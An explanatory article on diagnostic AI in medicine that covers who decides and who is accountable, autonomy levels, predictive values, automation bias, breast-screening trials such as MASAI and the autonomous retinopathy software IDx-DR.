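# AI and Healthcare Professionals in Diagnosis: Who Decides, Who Must Explain and Who Answers to the Patient

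## Who takes part in a diagnosis made with AI, and what they dispute

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that looks for disease in medical data, such as scans, blood results or the notes of a consultation. Developers build most of it by machine learning, in which they feed a program many past cases whose answers doctors already know and adjust it until its outputs match those answers. Some systems can now reach a diagnosis without a doctor, but few do so in practice. *Medical AI could move from treatment to prevention* (2026) reports work by Ahmad Guni and Hutan Ashrafian of Imperial College London, who place almost all AI in clinical use today in two classes. Advisory tools supplement the judgement of a clinician (any health professional who treats patients), while "co-pilots" share a task with a clinician who keeps control. Professionals therefore still make the final decision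 on most diagnoses, but people disagree about how long that should last and for which tasks.

In an invented but ordinary case, a 62-year-old woman has had a cough for two months, and her general practitioner (GP) sends her for a chest CT scan, a set of X-ray slices that a computer assembles into one picture. The hospital runs the scan through software that marks lung nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but sometimes an early cancer.

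Several people have made decisions that affect a patient before she hears the result of her lung scan. Years earlier, another hospital gave thousands of old scans to the company that makes the software, and someone at that hospital chose which patients to include and on what terms. If few of those patients resembled her, the software may be less accurate for her. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then cleared the software for an intended use, the purpose that the manufacturer states for it. Her own hospital bought it and decided which patients' scans it would analyse. A radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans, looks at the images and the software's marks and signs a report. Her GP or a lung specialist then tells her what the report means and perhaps whether software contributed to it.

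All of these people gave some kind of approval, but their approvals do not add up to one decision that somebody is responsible for. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on the legitimacy of clinical AI, treats the approvals of regulators, hospitals and professionals as answers to different questions, so no approval can stand in for another. Someone has to choose how suspicious a spot must look before the software marks it, and how many false alarms are worth one cancer found early. But a company can make these choices in its default settings, and a hospital can accept them when it buys the software, without anyone having to justify them in public.

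### What each party wants

Clinicians' wishes are the best documented. In *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 studies covering interviews with 689 people and focus groups with 402. Twenty of the studies dealt with clinicians, eight with patients and only one with hospital leaders. Doctors in these studies asked for proof that a tool works, explanations they can follow and software that fits into their working day. Some feared being replaced, and others feared losing their skills. Clinicians in a British project preferred AI that shows them relevant facts, such as a risk score, without recommending a treatment. The project's white paper, described in Today Headline's *AI's perceived burden hinders health care adoption, study finds*, warns that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing all the legal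 blame for decisions that faulty software shaped.

Healthcare professionals who raise these concerns may still be willing to hand over work. A nurse interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* would gladly let a system coordinate the next steps in a patient's care, provided she could know what it had done. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main US doctors' organisation, took a similar position in a framework it issued with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, writing that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, the framework also gives physicians the job of defining which tasks they must keep.

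AI companies want a market, and some of their leaders want AI to replace doctors in diagnosis altogether. Neal Khosla, who runs the company Curai Health, and the investor Vinod Khosla wrote a viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA* with University of Pennsylvania researchers. They argued that AI alone will probably do better at the thinking tasks of medicine than doctors, with or without AI, because the software keeps improving while doctors who rely on it lose skill. TechTarget quotes their forecast that AI will be ready for "maybe many" such workflows by 2030. Both Khoslas stand to gain if health systems believe that forecast.

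Hospitals have two roles in the woman's case, as buyers and as data holders, which control patient records and decide who may use them. As buyers, they want tools that staff will use. In one of the studies that Kuo and colleagues reviewed, 21 US hospital leaders named fit with the workflow and clinicians' support as the keys to adopting an AI for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals also depend on what the seller tells them. Pieces Technologies, whose AI wrote clinical summaries in at least four US hospital systems, settled with the Texas Attorney General in 2024 after an investigation found that the error rates it advertised were probably inaccurate. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* notes that no one had independently verified the error rate of these summaries, which doctors and nurses were relying on. What hospitals want as data holders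 is far less well studied. Kuo and colleagues found no such group in the literature, and disputes over patient records are better evidence of what it wants than surveys are.

Regulators need written distinctions that they can enforce. A product's stated intended use provides one, because software that marks nodules for a radiologist and software that sends healthy patients home are legally different products even if their code is the same. The European Union's AI Act provides another by defining a category of high-risk systems, which includes healthcare AI. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) lists the Act's duties for developers of these systems, who must manage foreseeable risks, keep records, and build the system so that a person can step in and prevent harm.

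Patients mostly want a professional involved, but the strength of that preference depends on the task. TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* reports a survey of 1,185 US patients about messages from their clinic. For questions about appointments or repeat prescriptions, 57.4% preferred a faster AI reply, but 63.1% would wait for a professional to answer a question about a new symptom or treatment. Preferring a professional does not give a patient the right to one, however. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* separates three things that a patient might have, which are a voice in how a hospital uses AI, a way to challenge a particular decision and get it reconsidered, and a practical way to avoid the AI. The woman with the cough may have none of them.

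### Why these roles are open to negotiation

Sociologists studied disputes of this kind long before AI, and three of their ideas recur in the cases. One of these, boundary work, comes from Gieryn (1983). *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* examines how scientists persuade the public that their work differs from other people's. Its main example is John Tyndall, a physicist in Victorian England, who stressed that science was practical and tested by experience when he was arguing against the clergy, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he was arguing against engineers. Gieryn concluded that such descriptions help scientists win authority and jobs, deny them to competitors and keep outsiders from interfering. A doctors' association does boundary work when it names trust and clinical judgement as the core of its work, because it is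 choosing features that software seems to lack, though its description may still be correct.

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott called the tie between a profession and its work its jurisdiction. He argued that professions can only be understood together, because one occupation's gain tends to be another's loss. They claim jurisdiction in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and the results can differ. For example, a statute may reserve diagnosis for doctors even though a nurse, or now a program, does much of it on the ward.

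The third idea, negotiated order, comes from Anselm Strauss. He and his colleagues found that formal rules in psychiatric hospitals determined only a small part of who did what. Staff negotiated the rest among themselves, and had to do so again when the arrangements lapsed. *Healing by negotiation* (Strauss, 1964) described these negotiations for general readers. A new machine in the reading room means that staff have to renegotiate such arrangements, whatever it is licensed to do.

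### From assistive to autonomous

Assistive AI sends its output to a professional, who makes the diagnosis. The output of autonomous AI takes effect for a patient without a professional reviewing that case first. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) in November 2026, proposed a finer scale with five levels. The examples below apply these levels to the woman's scan.

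| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Finds her earlier scans and the guideline on lung nodules |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Marks a nodule and estimates the chance of cancer; the radiologist makes the diagnosis |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Drafts the report and an order for a biopsy; neither goes out until the radiologist approves it for this patient |
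| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Issues a "no nodule" report by itself when a scan meets criteria the hospital has set, and sends all other scans to a radiologist |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Follows her for years, decides when she needs another scan and revises both diagnosis and plan as results arrive |

At A1 the system gives an opinion, and a person who agrees must still write the order. At A2 the system prepares the order, which then needs only a person's explicit, informed approval for that patient. At A3 the system acts within limits a person has set in advance, without anyone approving the individual case. A0 to A2 are therefore assistive, while A3 and A4 are autonomous.

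Liu and Liu classify a task together with the action that follows from it in a given workplace, so one product can sit at two levels at once. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) argue for such a mixture, in which the AI decides some cases alone and assists a clinician with the rest. A3 already exists in treatment. In 2025, for example, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a system that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, within targets and limits that a clinician has set (Hindustan Times, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*). A4 remains a proposal. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses a different scale, whose top level is a system that runs everything from checking the image to booking the follow-up, and concludes that no current system fully reaches that level.

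Liu and Liu accept that A1 or A2 may be the right level for some systems to stay at. Their scale is a proposal that others have yet to test, including whether two people would give the same system the same level.

### Counting errors, and catching them

Arguments about moving a system from A2 to A3 depend on how often it errs, and whether it misses disease or reports disease that isn't there. In an invented example, 200 people have the scan and 20 of them have lung cancer.

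| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alarm | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Software gives the all-clear | 2 | 162 | 164 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test identifies, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 162 of 180, also 90%. To judge how far to trust a result, a patient needs the predictive values instead. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right, here 18 of 36, or 50%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right, here 162 of 164, or about 99%.

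Predictive values depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested. If the same 20 cancers occur among 2,000 people and the software performs equally well, it raises 198 false alarms, and only 8% of its alarms are correct. A company can truthfully advertise 90% sensitivity and specificity, yet a hospital where cancer is this rare will get eleven false alarms for every cancer the software finds. Lowering the threshold for an alarm finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms.

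The difference between A1 and A3 matters most for the two patients the software missed. At A1, a radiologist also looks at their scans and may find what the software did not, while at A3 no person looks at them.

That second look protects patients only if it is a genuine check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have prevailed. It can lead a radiologist to follow a wrong mark, or to pass over a visible nodule because the software did not mark it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* concludes that advice to which clinicians routinely defer has much of the effect of a decision, whatever it is called. A system classed as A1 can therefore operate nearer to A3 when clinicians are busy. Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. In one study that Kuo and colleagues reviewed, radiologists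 in two of three departments made little use of accurate tools. Experiments that measure automation bias directly in radiologists are covered under breast screening.

*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of studies, treats a required signature as a record that a checkpoint exists, not as proof that the signer has control. Control depends on whether the signer has the time, information and competence to judge the output, and the practical power to stop it.

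### Who answers for a missed cancer

Suppose the woman is one of the two. In her case, responsibility, accountability and liability are different things, though Bagave and colleagues found that writers on healthcare AI often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility is having a task to do. The company had to test its software, the hospital had to check that it worked on local patients, and the radiologist had to read the scan. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to those it affects and to accept the consequences. Somebody has to tell the woman what went wrong and put right what still can be. Liability, one form of accountability, is the legal duty to compensate her for harm.

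The radiologist may be responsible for the reading but unable to explain it, because how the software reached its result is hidden. The company may know how the software reached that result but never meet the patient. *Accountability for large language models in health care*, which concerns AI that produces text, proposes that vendors, institutions and clinical services divide up responsibility for foreseeable failures before anyone uses the system. The AMA reached a similar position in a further framework in October 2026, which would assign accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). By that test, a radiologist with forty seconds per scan should carry less of the blame than one with ten minutes, and the manager who set the pace should carry some of it.

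The AMA's framework is not binding, and there is little evidence on what happens to patients after an error. The nursing review found no study that had evaluated accountability or redress after a mistake involving AI. Compensation rules differ by country, and the law is often unclear too. In a World Health Organization survey of its European region, released in November 2025, only four countries reported liability standards for errors by AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*.

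## Radiologists and breast screening: AI shares the reading, a radiologist decides

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes breast radiologists as scarce in many countries. Screening managers hope that AI will let the ones they have cover more women. In 2016, by contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years software would read images better than they could. In the same year Chockley and Emanuel published *The End of Radiology?*, a journal article on the specialty's future.

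Radiologists responded to the forecasts partly by describing their work differently. For *How artificial intelligence is reshaping the autonomy and boundary work of radiologists*, Lombi and Rossero (2024) interviewed 12 Italian radiologists in 2021, all from departments testing or using AI. They asked about autonomy, the freedom to make one's own clinical decisions, and about authority, which means that others treat one's reading of an image as decisive.

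Most of the 12 thought their autonomy was safe because they sign the report. One said that after signing "I can never make the excuse: 'But, the computer told me'". Another compared AI to an automatic gearbox, which changes gear while the driver still drives the car. Only one disagreed. He thought a doctor loses some autonomy when a machine processes the data first, but that the loss is worth accepting if it means fewer errors.

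They were less sure of their authority, and worried that other doctors, such as surgeons or lung specialists, might use AI to read scans without waiting for the radiologist's report. One interviewee had already warned a colleague against becoming a "DIY-radiologist". This is the competition between occupations that Abbott described, except that here one occupation would use software to compete with another.

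Lombi and Rossero found two strategies of argument in the interviews. The first is that radiologists are doctors who interpret a whole case, while software only describes a picture. One radiologist pointed out that an X-ray taken ten years after lung surgery can be normal for that patient, yet software will classify it as diseased. The second is that working with AI is a new expertise, which raises radiologists above clinicians who lack it and above colleagues who avoid AI. Both are boundary work, but they are slightly at odds, much as Tyndall's two descriptions of science were. The first defines radiologists' expertise by what software cannot do, while the second includes the use of software in that expertise.

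Eleven of the 12 interviewees were men, and Lombi and Rossero accept that their sample probably leaned towards enthusiasts. One radiologist told them that no AI software was yet in clinical practice. So most of these doctors were making a prediction when they said that AI leaves their autonomy intact.

### Front-line staff, managers and leaders

A larger English study found much more unease. Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta (2024), in *The AI of the Beholder*, interviewed 40 people who worked in radiology, many of them in the National Health Service's breast screening programme. Sixteen were front-line staff, eight both practised and managed a unit, and sixteen were leaders, either academics or officers of professional bodies.

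Front-line staff described AI as an intruder. One said that if the software highlights an area a reader has missed, she has to look again, "so, essentially, it's in control of you". Staff expected more false alarms and more women frightened by recall letters. They also worried about getting enough practice. One had to read 5,000 mammograms (breast X-rays) a year to keep up her skills, and asked where she would find the other 2,500 if a machine read half of them.

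Managers described the same software as a way to cover staff shortages. They hoped to hand over routine work and free staff for tasks that need a person, but complained that old hospital computers might not run it. The leaders saw AI as a chance to expand the profession. One expected radiology to become a specialty driven by data instead of images, and to attract different people.

The Italian and English findings conflict less than they seem to. Lombi and Rossero's team recruited its 12 interviewees with help from medical researchers who knew Italy's experts on AI in radiology, so they probably had more in common with the English leaders than with someone who reads mammograms all day. The English study is also a reason for some caution about statements from professional bodies, because the officers who write them belong to the group that expects to gain from AI.

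### Using the output, ignoring it and answering for it

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) watched radiologists at work instead of relying on what people expect or remember in interviews. They studied three departments of a large US hospital, where radiologists used AI tools to look for breast cancer and lung cancer and to estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first opinion and came without reasons. Only the lung radiologists regularly took the results into account. They had made a habit of working out what the tool might have responded to and comparing that with the grounds for their own opinion.

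A signed report from that hospital would look the same whether or not the radiologist had taken the AI's output into account. A patient who knew the hospital used AI to look for breast cancer could easily have assumed that it had contributed to her diagnosis, though it usually had not.

In two Danish hospitals, Galsgaard and Buch found habits like those of the lung radiologists. *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices* describes how radiologists and radiographers (who take the images) learned when to trust, question or override an AI suggestion. Galsgaard and Buch treat this as a new kind of expertise and reject the idea that professionals must lose whatever AI gains. The process fits Strauss's account, since staff worked out among themselves what no rule had told them.

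Responsibility was harder to work out. One of the English front-line staff said that dismissing a spot the software had marked, and then learning that the woman had cancer, would be worse than overruling a colleague. When two human readers disagree, they can send the case to arbitration, where someone else looks again, but she did not know how that would work when one of the readers was a machine. Another asked who is responsible if the computer makes a mistake. (Mock-jury experiments, covered under liability, test how jurors treat a radiologist in this position.) The radiologists in Italy were clear that whoever signs is responsible, but that does not help the signer decide when to overrule the software.

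### How the MASAI trial divided the reading

Breast screening is the best-tested example of AI taking over part of the reading. European programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists look at every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a pooled estimate that the second reader adds only 0.44 cancers for every 1,000 women screened, or about one for every 2,300. Nearly all of these women are healthy, so the second radiologist spends most of her time confirming that mammograms show no cancer.

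The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could choose which mammograms need that second look. It ran at four sites in south-west Sweden, within the national screening programme, and compared ordinary double reading with the following procedure.

1. A program called Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
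2. A mammogram with a score of 1 to 9 goes to one radiologist. A score of 10 sends it to two, and the second can see what the first concluded.
3. The radiologist sees the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above the software also marks suspicious spots, but the radiologist should switch these marks on only after reading the image without them.
4. The riskiest 1% or so of mammograms carry an extra flag. The instructions were to recall these women for further tests unless the flag was an obvious false alarm.
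5. The radiologist clears the woman or recalls her. Doubtful cases can go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

A radiologist therefore makes every decision to recall or clear a woman, while the software determines how many people read her mammogram. On Liu and Liu's scale, the software's marks are advice (A1), but its sorting is closer to bounded delegated action (A3), because it removes the second reader from a woman's mammogram without anyone approving that choice in her case.

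A woman is unlikely to know that AI helped read her mammogram. Lund University, which ran the trial, says that she notices no difference because the software is used only after she has gone home. During the trial, women could at least opt out. The invitation letters explained the study, and 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening did so.

### What the trial found

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and later excluded 19 of them. Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found and the work involved. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the same women for at least two years to count interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

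| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

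In MASAI, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms. This result addresses the fears of the English front-line staff, one of whom had said that only evidence of more cancers found could justify using AI on anxious patients.

Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, which they defined in advance as no more than 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain that difference, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Because 18% is just under the 20% limit, AI-supported screening met this criterion, but the trial did not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

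Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, did rise by more than chance would easily explain. The interval rates work out at 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it. The rise came mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since only 11 fewer surfaced later. Some of the other 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at the next round, and finding them early may spare a woman harsher treatment. Others might never have caused any trouble, and women with these cancers are harmed by the diagnosis itself, which doctors call overdiagnosis.

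Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think that most of the extra cancers mattered. The additional invasive tumours were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and they included more of the aggressive types. Each group had three low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless. However, the largest increase in invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive-looking, which rose from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds should help to settle the matter, because effective early detection ought to leave fewer advanced cancers to find, but MASAI covered only one round (AJMC, 2026).

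AI-supported reading took about 115,000 readings per 100,000 women, compared with about 207,000 for double reading (slightly over two per woman, because consensus meetings also count). That saves roughly 92,000 readings. Nobody timed the radiologists, but if they read 50 an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, the saving is 1,840 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person.

The same figures support the worry about practice. If every reader needs 5,000 mammograms a year, 207,000 readings are enough for 41 readers and 115,000 for only 23. A country short of radiologists may welcome that at first, but the procedure also relies on experienced readers. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone, and a programme with fewer readings has fewer places to train them.

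All 16 radiologists worked in one unit, with one make of X-ray machine and one AI product. Most were experienced, and they recalled few women by international standards. A programme with less experienced radiologists, or one that recalls many more women, might get different results.

### Other ways of dividing the work

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports PRAIM, a German study that added AI to a screening programme but kept the two radiologists who independently read each mammogram. The software labelled images it rated as normal and showed a warning when a radiologist was about to clear an image it rated as highly suspicious. The study covered 463,094 women. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled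 about the same share of women in both groups. PRAIM was large and took place in ordinary clinical practice, but it was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the mammograms they read with it may have differed from the others.

Denmark has gone further in routine screening, where one radiologist reads the mammograms that software scores as probably normal and two read the rest. The same review reports that after the change, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women, and radiologists' workload fell by a third. These figures compare two periods, so other changes between them could have contributed.

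In Stockholm, a trial called ScreenTrustCAD tested using AI to replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. Two radiologists and the software all read the same mammograms, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and that AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference small enough to count as no worse. Even with AI alone, the software only selected which mammograms to discuss, and radiologists at a consensus meeting decided whom to recall.

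| | What the software does | What it leaves to radiologists | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI (Sweden) | Chooses one reader or two; marks suspicious spots | Reading every image; every recall | 5.0 and 6.4 |
| Danish programme | Chooses one reader or two | Reading every image; every recall | 7.0 and 8.2 |
| PRAIM (Germany) | Labels normal images; warns about suspicious ones | Two readings of every image; every recall | 5.7 and 6.7 |
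| ScreenTrustCAD (Sweden) | Takes the place of one reader | One reading of every image; every recall | 4% more with AI |

The rows describe different populations and software, so they cannot be used to rank the four designs. But none of these programmes lets software recall a woman, or clear her without at least one radiologist having looked at her images, apart from ScreenTrustCAD's calculation for AI alone.

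Radiologists in MASAI did not recall most of the women to whom the software gave a score of 10. It gave that score to 3,800 women in the AI group, and radiologists recalled 1,110 women from the whole group. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have more than tripled the number of women worried by a recall. Radiologists were instructed to recall the 655 women with the extra flag unless the alarm was plainly false, but they recalled only 39% of them.

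### Whether one reader is an independent check

The single radiologist's contribution is harder to judge when the software has found nothing. Suppose the software gives low scores to ten mammograms that show cancer. A radiologist who would have spotted seven on her own is a valuable safeguard. If the low scores reassure her so much that she spots only two, most of that safeguard is lost, even though she has looked at every image and signed every report.

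Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them a suggested grade for each that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of these grades wrong. When the suggested grade was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded correctly about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Lombi and Rossero's interviewees had mostly shown little concern about this bias.

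The experiment probably overstates the danger in a real clinic. Nobody's health depended on the answers, only five of the radiologists were in the most experienced group, and a commercial product that erred this often would not last long on the market. Later evidence is more encouraging. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they told cancers from healthy tissue more accurately in about the same time, and they spent longer looking at areas with a tumour. They also looked at less of the breast overall, which is efficient when the software is right but raises the risk of overlooking something it has missed.

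Lång and colleagues say they deliberately used automation bias in MASAI by showing radiologists the software's score. They expected a low score to make radiologists more hesitant to raise a false alarm, and a high score to make them more hesitant to dismiss a real cancer. Because false alarms did not increase, they concluded that the bias had done no visible harm, but they warned that radiologists might come to rely too much on the software over time.

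Their evidence is good for high scores, where radiologists overruled the software hundreds of times, but much weaker for low scores. In their analysis of the first 80,000 women, 30,464 had a score between 1 and 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. Those six may have been nearly all there was to find, or a more suspicious reader might have found more, and we cannot tell which from the false-alarm rate. The interval cancers, which include those that a reassured reader missed, give a partial answer, because there were no more of them than under double reading. That is good evidence that the whole arrangement is safe, but it does not show that the radiologist would catch the software's mistakes if the software got worse, for instance after an update or on a new X-ray machine.

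So the single reader in MASAI is not an independent check. Ordinary double reading in that part of Sweden was not fully independent either, because the second radiologist could see the first one's conclusion. Patients in the trial did at least as well with AI-supported reading as with ordinary double reading.

A programme that wants independent readings can hide the software's result until the radiologist has finished. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how ScreenTrustCAD did this, revealing the result only at the consensus meeting. Hernström and colleagues note that detection rose only 4–5% in Swedish and Hungarian studies in which AI joined a single reader, against 29% in MASAI. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come partly from showing radiologists the software's score and marks. Different software could also explain the gap. If showing the result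 does help radiologists find more cancers, a programme has to weigh that gain against their ability to tell when the software is failing.

There will also be pressure to drop the remaining reader of low-scoring mammograms. In that early analysis, these mammograms took up about two-thirds of the readings in the AI group and yielded six of its 244 cancers. A manager short of radiologists could reasonably ask why anyone should read 5,000 images to find one tumour. Software that clears patients by itself already exists for chest X-rays. Lång and colleagues kept a radiologist on every mammogram partly to keep false alarms down and partly to meet existing medical and legal requirements, as the law on software reading alone was still uncertain.

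## Diabetic eye disease: an AI that diagnoses and a maker that accepts liability

The FDA had by then authorised software that reads medical images with no doctor checking them. In April 2018 it allowed IDx, a small company in Iowa, to sell IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage high blood sugar does to blood vessels in the retina. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics and the product LumineticsCore.

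Retinopathy can cause blindness, and treatment works best when it starts early. Doctors therefore advise people with diabetes to have regular eye examinations, but fewer than half of US patients do. IDx designed its software for primary care clinics, which these patients already visit.

### What happens in the clinic

An ordinary member of the clinic's staff takes the photographs. In the trial that supported the authorisation, the operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. They took two pictures of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. A first program checked within seconds whether the pictures were sharp and well exposed and showed the right area. If the pictures failed three times, the operator used drops to widen the patient's pupils, waited up to half an hour and could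 try three more times.

A second program then looks for signs of disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It has a separate detector for each sign, and another algorithm combines their outputs into a single result. If that result is "more than mild" retinopathy, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina, the software recommends that the doctor refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another test in a year, according to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*.

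A specialist examines the patients whom the software refers before anyone treats them, so a false alarm means an unnecessary visit and some worry. Patients with a negative result are not tested again for a year, and nobody looks at their photographs. For them, the software's answer is final until the next test. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, describes the software as selecting patients for referral, not giving final diagnoses, but this is true only of the patients it refers. On Liu and Liu's scale, the software's role is bounded delegated action (A3).

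The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* limits the software's use to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to photographs from one camera, the Topcon NW400. It also warns patients not to rely on the software for any other disease. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result. That result concerned only retinopathy, whereas an eye specialist might also have noticed the hollow.

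### The 2017 trial

IDx paid for the trial, which ran at ten US primary care sites from January to July 2017. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, was the trial's lead author. An outside firm locked the software beforehand and gave the company no access to it or to the results until the trial ended.

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, and the researchers could analyse results for 819. To establish the reference standard (the answer that counts as correct), specialist photographers took three-dimensional pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina as the clinic's pictures. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote. Patients also had optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures the thickness of the retina.

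The software detected 173 of the 198 people whose pictures showed more than mild disease, and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After the planned statistical adjustments, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images, where the experts graded the same pictures that the software analyzed. Buyers should expect a similar drop from laboratory figures for other products.

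These estimates exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the company had discussed with the FDA. However, the formal test for sensitivity required only that it exceed 75%, and the data are compatible with a true value as low as 81.8%. Forty people had no complete expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, so the missing data do not undermine the main result.

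The trial is less reassuring about which patients get a result at all. Abràmoff and colleagues found that race had no significant effect on accuracy. They also reported no significant racial difference between the participants they could analyse and the 73 they could not, yet Black participants made up 28% of those analysed and 47% of the 73. Cataracts and other clouding of the lens were also much more common among the 73.

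### A thousand patients

Suppose a group of clinics tests 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have more than mild retinopathy, and the software performs as it did in the trial.

| | More than mild disease | No disease, or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software says refer | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| Software says test again in a year | 13 | 816 | 829 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The software finds 87 cases, misses 13 and sends 84 people to a specialist unnecessarily. Almost half of the referrals are false alarms, and about one in 64 of the people it clears has the disease. The table assumes everyone gets a result. In the trial, about 4% of patients got no result, even after eye drops. Clinics would have to send them to a specialist too.

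Most of the 13 would probably not be in immediate danger. Of the 25 people the software missed in the trial, only one had sight-threatening disease on the expert photographs. If swelling visible only on the OCT scan is included, the software missed four of 51 people with sight-threatening disease. A test a year later may find what the first one missed, provided the patient comes back and the software does not miss it again.

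What would happen to these 1,000 people without the software matters as much. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, examining the eye directly, found between 33% and 73% of the cases that expert photographs revealed. If half of the 100 people with disease see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% of cases, about 37 get a diagnosis and 63 do not. This calculation is rough and uses figures chosen by the maker's researchers, and the 87 people whom the software finds still have to attend the specialist's appointment. Even so, the software would do worse only in a clinic with very poor follow-up.

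Unlike people who skip an eye examination, these 13 believe that somebody has checked their eyes, so that comparison does not settle what the clinic owes them. The clinic should explain what happened, because it ordered the test, passed on the result and will see the patient again. As with the missed lung cancer, however, the maker is better placed to find out why the software failed, especially as it keeps the source code private. It would be fair for the clinic to tell the patient and arrange treatment, and for the maker to give the clinic an explanation of the failure to pass on.

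Someone also has to notice the error. If a specialist elsewhere finds advanced disease two years later, the clinic won't learn that its earlier negative result may have been wrong unless someone tells it.

### Results since the trial

The FDA cleared an updated version of the software in 2022, for which Innolitics' *K213037* (2022) lists a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07%. The company obtained these figures by running the new version on data from the original trial. That is a reasonable check that the update had not made the software worse, but it provides no evidence from new patients.

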